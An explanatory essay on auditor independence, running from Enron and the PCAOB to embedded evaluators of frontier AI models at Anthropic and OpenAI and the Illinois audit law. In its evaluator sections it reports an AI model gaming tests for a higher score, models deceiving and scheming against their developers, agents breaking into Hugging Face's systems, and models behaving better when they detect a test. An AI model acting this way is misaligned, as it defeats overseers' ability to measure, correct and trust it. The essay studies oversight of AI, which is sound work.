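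In 2000, before Enron collapsed, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting to companies they audited. Several senators objected, and former SEC staff said that the accounting industry lobbied for a cut in the agency's budget. Levitt backed down, and the final rule mainly required companies to disclose the fees. Investors could therefore look up how much Enron was paying Andersen, but the disclosure didn't prevent their losses.

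In January 2002 Andersen fired the partner in charge of Enron's audit. Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* recounts that the firm had disclosed destroying thousands of documents and emails after learning of an SEC investigation. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice that June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

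The criminal case was about the documents, so it never settled whether consulting income had corrupted the audit. Broader research supports the suspicion. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services later. In another study, garages that tested car emissions passed more dirty cars if they had other services to sell. But a study of accountants' reports for takeover targets found no such effect on quality.

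### The 2002 reforms

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and fines them for bad audits. Listed companies and brokerages fund the board through a compulsory levy, and the SEC appoints its members. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and has to publish a report on each inspection.

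The Act also banned auditors from selling bookkeeping, internal auditing and certain other services to the companies they audit. The partner leading an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, now chooses the auditor.

Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same firm for decades. An auditor now has to worry about the PCAOB as well as the client, but it can still lose the client by being too strict.

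### Whether financial audits improved

The best evidence for the reforms concerns inspections. In one study that *Outsider Oversight* cites, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. In another, inspections drove some of the weaker auditors out of the market. The evidence for changing audit partners is weaker. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes. A new partner also knows less about the client.

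The PCAOB's figures are harder to interpret. Its inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates of these deficiencies for the six largest firms.

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
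|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

More than 20 years after the Act, inspectors were still finding serious gaps in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. The PCAOB picks mostly risky audits to inspect, so this rate can't be applied to all of the firms' audits. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Smaller audit markets look worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

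The sudden improvement in 2025 came as the regulator was weakening. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the auditors had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, while the earlier trend suggested a rate of 14% to 17%. The post puts the odds of a fall that large occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the PCAOB had dated all four firms' reports on the same day the year before, but this time spread them over nine weeks, with EY's last. Audit firms can challenge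 draft findings in private, so some may have persuaded the board to remove them.

The post calls this speculation. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Big Four's results had already begun to improve before the upheaval at the PCAOB. The change is probably not due to chance, but the calculation can't rule out that inspectors picked easier audits in 2025. Inspection results depend on both the auditor and the inspector, and the public can't separate their effects. The law also bars the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG.

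Andersen's collapse also reduced the five biggest audit firms to four. These four now audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value, and they do most of the platform audits under Europe's Digital Services Act. With so few firms, a regulator can less credibly threaten to close one, because many large companies would then have hardly any auditors to hire.

### The implants that passed inspection

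Official approval of the auditor doesn't help much if the auditor never examines the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier approved under European law to assess medical devices, had audited PIP's quality system for years. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence.

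French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to visit unannounced, test the devices or read such records, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland's certificate had much the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI.

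### What Raji and her co-authors recommend for AI

*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit systems in fields ranging from organic food to nursing homes. In every system where a company chooses and pays an outside auditor, the auditor must be accredited. AI companies were also choosing and paying their auditors, but those auditors did not need accreditation.

Raji and her co-authors propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors or pay them from a central fund. They also want an oversight board, partly modelled on the PCAOB, that could discipline auditors and restrict what other services they sell. They prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the number of practitioners without clearly improving their work. Others have since proposed similar oversight boards for AI.

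The 2022 paper "Outsider Oversight" calls poor access to data and systems the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Companies often object that access would expose their secrets, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face-recognition software through an interface that protects the companies' models. An oversight board could vet auditors and arrange similar access for them.

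The paper also recommends asking narrower questions. An auditor can do more with "Does this advertising system break the Fair Housing Act?" than with "Is it biased?" The paper suggests using a national register of complaints about algorithms to decide which systems to audit, but warns that some groups complain less than others. People in poor neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems in their streets. It also calls for a register of audit results, available at least in summary, so that a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad report.

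These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from very different fields. The authors acknowledge that they were selective and that one safeguard may work only alongside another. For instance, better access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A pollution reading is easy to check by repeating the measurement. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and test for the same pollutant with the same equipment. These repeat tests made it possible to catch false readings and pay for accurate ones.

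A few AI audits could work this way. New York's bias audits are arithmetic on a table of hiring results, so the city could combine the random re-runs that Eticas proposed with random assignment of auditors and a levy on employers to pay the auditors. But two honest auditors could disagree about how carefully a platform had assessed its effect on elections, so a second audit wouldn't settle the question. A bonus for matching the second auditor would reward the first for guessing the second's opinion.

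Profits are harder to measure than smoke, but accountants have detailed rules for deciding when a sale counts as income or a debt belongs on the books. Enron found ways around such rules, but a PCAOB inspector can still use them to judge an auditor's work. Many AI harms have no comparable rules. An overseer of AI auditors could check their finances and record-keeping from the start, but it couldn't tell whether their verdicts were right until there were agreed criteria.

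Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and the rules required each to take the same set of measurements on visits of about a day. An auditor of a complicated AI system may need months to understand it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit AI audits too, though they would give auditors more time to grow close to their clients.

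Gujarat's plants cut their pollution only where an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. New York's bias-audit law has no penalty for a low impact ratio, so making audits there more honest might change little.

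## METR and other evaluators of frontier models

Several of the best-known organisations that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are funded by donations or public money, unlike Gujarat's old auditors, who depended on the plants for their fees. But they still need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model or read the company's internal records. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators can see much more than before, but they also have more to lose if they fall out with the company.

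### Who the evaluators are and who funds them

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the frontier developers, but it uses the companies' models free of charge, in amounts it calls "significant".

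Some of METR's ties to developers are indirect. Donors to METR have followed recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR could meet part of this objection by keeping staff with such ties off the relevant work, but Gyges also thinks it has too few staff.

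Transluce, also a nonprofit, makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents have done. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads the organisation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

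Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. In its first year, it showed that a language model under pressure could deceive the people it was working for (Apollo Research, 2024). It has since tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.6 in July 2026 (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so a company it assesses could become a customer. It has worked with OpenAI on research into training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now have to judge methods it helped to study. This conflict is milder than that of a consultant auditing a policy she wrote, because Apollo's role was to look for weaknesses in the methods.

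Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in its $50 million funding round in 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. It is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, despite Anthropic's stake and OpenAI's reported interest in buying it.

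Irregular, a security company funded by venture capital, sells AI developers tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The largest commercial testing contract belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September 2026 as the first embedded evaluator of its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it believes the money should come from a common pool or a government. Anthropic says neither source exists yet.

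Accenture is also Anthropic's biggest user of Claude Code, its programming tool, so it is a customer as well as a supplier. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of the firm's revenue. Arthur Andersen's chief executive offered much the same defence about Enron, and it has the same weakness here. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm.)

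The British and American governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from developers, but they have relied on developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. They also recruit from the same small group of experts. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI and founded the centre where METR began. Both bodies also depend on politics. In spring 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted reports that the American centre was getting a new director, Chris Fall.

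Evaluators have had a large part in writing the rules for their own work. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce also joined Brundage and colleagues in proposing a system of frontier audits and levels of assurance. These evaluators know the work better than almost anyone, and they would also get much of the resulting business.

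### From short tests to continuing access

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Testers typically received a model shortly before its release, ran their own tests and wrote a summary for the developer to publish with the model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as its outside testers. For o3, it gave them early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, as well as the versions it was about to release.

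METR was uncomfortable with people calling its early work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did this work under confidentiality agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 than the earlier o1. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from o3, so its results may understate the model's abilities. It still caught o3 manipulating tests to get a higher score.

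More time wouldn't have solved every problem. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough:

- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then.
- The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. A tester who has only the model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.
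- The model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo illustrates the first problem with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour had appeared much earlier in development than the usual tests take place, so Apollo argues that those tests could not have caught it.

By then METR had begun to examine the companies themselves. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the raw "chains of thought" that the models write while working out an answer. Because the study covered a fixed month and wasn't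 tied to a product launch, it was harder for a developer to rush the testers by timing a release.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and to let outside evaluators check that they had done so. He promised METR or a similar organisation "employee-like access" at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started, and OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November.

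### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions on what it describes as narrow grounds. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited publishing rights.

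OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different assignment.

Apollo has sent six people for four months to check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.) METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the first phase covers no other runs.

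Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. It can ask for more access as it goes, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for them. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right, because Goodfire is closer to a consultant under the definitions that apply to other auditors.

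The assessors have openly acknowledged limits on their access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

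The table applies the six questions about independence to METR's work at Anthropic and to the four agreements at OpenAI.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors for its part; Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing |
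| What else does the auditor sell or hope to get? | Continued access and free use of models | The same, plus possible customers for Apollo's and Goodfire's products |
| What may it see? | Roughly what an employee can | Selected models, records and people |
| What may it publish? | Its conclusions, with redactions | Its conclusions, with redactions and possible delays |
| Who can punish it? | Anthropic can end the access | OpenAI can end or refuse to extend the access |

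The weakest point in each arrangement is that the company chooses its own auditor. Neither company picked an obviously lenient one, but either could choose badly later. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. As Gyges argues, the comparison fails on the last question in the table, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

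Anthropic's terms are better on access, but OpenAI has the more detailed public procedure for disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so someone at OpenAI senior to the managers under review will know what the public version leaves out.

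Two of OpenAI's restrictions on publishing could matter a great deal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. The evaluators wanted to be inside the company partly because such models can be dangerous before release, but Transluce will be able to warn only the committee about them, not the public. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that staff routinely switched off a monitor, and no record showed it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the claim. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential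 to the agreement.

Working inside a company can also make auditors reluctant to criticise it. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warned that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Short, rotating assignments would reduce this risk, but new auditors need time to learn where everything is. OpenAI's protocols do cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

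### Why developers want control

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out their reasons for limiting outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers want to choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders, so that the effort goes where it is most likely to reveal something. If a model is nowhere near a dangerous level of ability, a spot check of the developer's own tests may be enough. A model close to that level might also need outsiders to try their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards.

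The Forum gives the example of repeating a developer's tests, which would require an outside assessor to have a nearly identical model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and a lot of time and computing power. Even a perfect repeat can give a different result, because models don't always answer the same way. Some tests also rely on the company's trade secrets or on systems it can't safely share. Few outside organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare.

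The security argument is a good one, because an organisation with access to four companies' unreleased models is an obvious target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. The key was for models that anyone can use, and METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information. It tries to limit the damage a leak could do by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and telling only the researchers working on an unreleased model which company made it (METR, 2026).

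Security can justify making evaluators work on company laptops in a company office, but it is a weaker reason for letting the company decide which questions they ask. In September, OpenAI published a list of four areas for assessors to examine, including whether its safety arguments hold up and whether its safeguards resist attack. The areas are sensible, and OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions. But its principles also give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay protects the public when the company needs time to fix a security hole, but mainly protects managers when the problem is that they ignored a warning.

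### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both sides gave public accounts, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

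The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to tell it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Korbak and Balesni had also worked for evaluators. Their 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists Korbak at the British institute and Balesni at Apollo, so they may have had a broader idea than OpenAI did of what an evaluator should know.

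The effect on other employees may matter more for embedded assessors than who was right. Most discussion of auditors' independence concerns what a client can do to the auditor, but a client can also weaken an audit by making its own staff afraid to talk. If an OpenAI engineer with doubts about a safety test now approached an assessor, the assessor would have to tell the company before they could talk in detail, unless the engineer was on the approved list. The engineer would also know that three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, was about contact with an evaluator.

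### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's publications about Anthropic are the best available evidence on how evaluators behave under these pressures. Anthropic periodically reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of these reports. The Frontier Model Forum would call this a holistic review, in which outsiders judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without necessarily repeating the tests. METR published the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025.

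For one early review of an Anthropic report, METR says it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic sometimes changed its report while METR was reviewing it. In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and a revised version it had received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It did the same for another report in May (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews is good practice because it lets readers see what METR thought of a report before Anthropic revised it.

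In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering the period up to mid-July. One section dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model sabotaging important work to pursue its own aims. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low, up from very low, although it thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

METR published its review of that section on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. That main reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic was releasing new models every few months.

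METR was far more critical of the argument in Anthropic's risk report than of its conclusion. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. METR's agreement with the conclusion therefore gives limited reassurance.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public this, but readers can't see the examples and judge for themselves.

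### Whether dependence on access softens findings

The October review is evidence against the simplest version of critics' claim that an evaluator will go easy on a developer whose goodwill it needs. METR's staff had just moved into Anthropic's offices, and METR published a judgement that few companies would want quoted. Two days later, it announced that its work with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. Neither company appears to have punished METR, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor less than a month after that announcement.

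A subtler version of the claim could still be true, because METR criticised Anthropic's methods but accepted its rating, and most people will remember the rating. A developer can tolerate a good deal of criticism from an evaluator that ends up agreeing with it, particularly if the developer has just raised its own estimate of the risk. A better test would be for METR to conclude that the risk was high when Anthropic was calling it low and wanted to release a model, but no published METR review of Anthropic has yet created such a conflict. Repeat measurements exposed Gujarat's auditors, but nobody who has the same access as METR and doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill has repeated METR's work, so outsiders can't tell whether METR held anything back.

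METR's next assessment came closer to a disagreement. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

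The same assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic, which had no veto, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this work Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than "narrow redactions" suggests. Anthropic said it aimed to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed in general terms the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier in the year, METR had reported that, with exceptions it noted, redactions in its four-company study had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

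Anthropic's reason is believable, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to its rivals and possibly dangerous to publish. But readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator could show the unredacted version to a regulator or to a rival evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, who could then say whether they agreed.

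### Models that recognise a test

AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is a problem even for an honest evaluator with complete access. Gujarat's engineers didn't face this problem when they measured chimneys. Tests usually take place in artificial settings, with invented companies or convenient opportunities to misbehave, and models have learned a great deal about how people test them. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the result may not show how it acts when it picks up no such signs.

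In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model didn't necessarily change its behaviour each time, but if a model did, an evaluation could understate its danger. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it suspected a test. In 1,000 of these tasks an evaluator should see about 50 incidents. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the tasks, the evaluator would see about two, and might reasonably conclude that the model was 25 times safer than it was.

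Models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, models tended to reason longer and more critically and to give more cautious answers. Older models sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that newer models no longer do this, which makes the effect harder to spot, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

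Chiodo's answer is to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. The need for such samples is one of the strongest arguments for letting evaluators work inside a company, because the company holds records of its models doing real work. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes checking whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and METR can read records of what models did during the training run it is studying. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A model that has never had a chance to do something catastrophic will have a clean record, so evaluators still need artificial tests for the rarest and worst cases, where a model has the most reason to suspect it is being tested.

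## Laws and pledges that require audits of frontier developers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their outside evaluators and can end the arrangement. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law that will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California passed two laws on who may do such work, and six companies promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by 31 December. These measures should bring auditors a good deal of business, but they leave most questions about audit quality unanswered.

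### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither state requires an audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

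The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares small companies the expense, but revenue is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would be exempt even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

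The Act covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover biased hiring, the industry's original subject.

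From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. From the same date, or 90 days after it first counts as large, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this part of the Act.

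The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier safety. It doesn't need a licence or accreditation, so an accounting firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists as contractors.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other, a term the Act doesn't define. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would presumably rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor. Accenture is a harder case, because it is both a supplier and a customer of Anthropic but might not own any of it. The Act doesn't stop an auditor from selling advice to the same client, and it doesn't limit how long a developer can keep one auditor. Europe's Digital Services Act restricts both.

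Auditors get better terms on access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. These restrictions are a sensible protection against theft, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct tests of the models, so a developer that preferred a review of its documents could dispute an auditor's claim that they are necessary.

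The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any important failures, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve the work.

The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It can first redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. This is probably the Act's worst flaw, since the officials who enforce it may not be able to read the findings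 that matter most. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research showed how much evidence a developer can remove for plausible reasons. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to bring one.

The emergency management agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its identity, owners and contacts. Only the attorney general can sue over the audit or the framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, misleading the public about compliance, and breaking the company's own framework. A bad audit report isn't itself a violation, although the attorney general could use it to decide what to investigate. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the Digital Services Act's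 maximum of 6% would be $30 million.

The Act also covers models that people use in Illinois, so a developer would gain little by moving out of the state. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires audits.

### An audit against the developer's own framework

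The Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company follows a document that the company wrote. Suppose two developers test whether their models help untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. In both tests, 10% of people succeed without the model and 18% succeed with it. If the first developer's framework requires extra safeguards when a model at least doubles the success rate, and the second's requires them when the rate rises by at least half, only the second developer has to add safeguards.

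Both developers release their models without the safeguards. The first has followed its framework, because 18% is less than double 10%, and it can expect the auditor to report no violation on this point. The second has broken its framework and could face a fine, though its model is no more dangerous than the first's. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to set its thresholds high or describe them vaguely. Platforms that propose the benchmarks for their own European audits have the same incentive.

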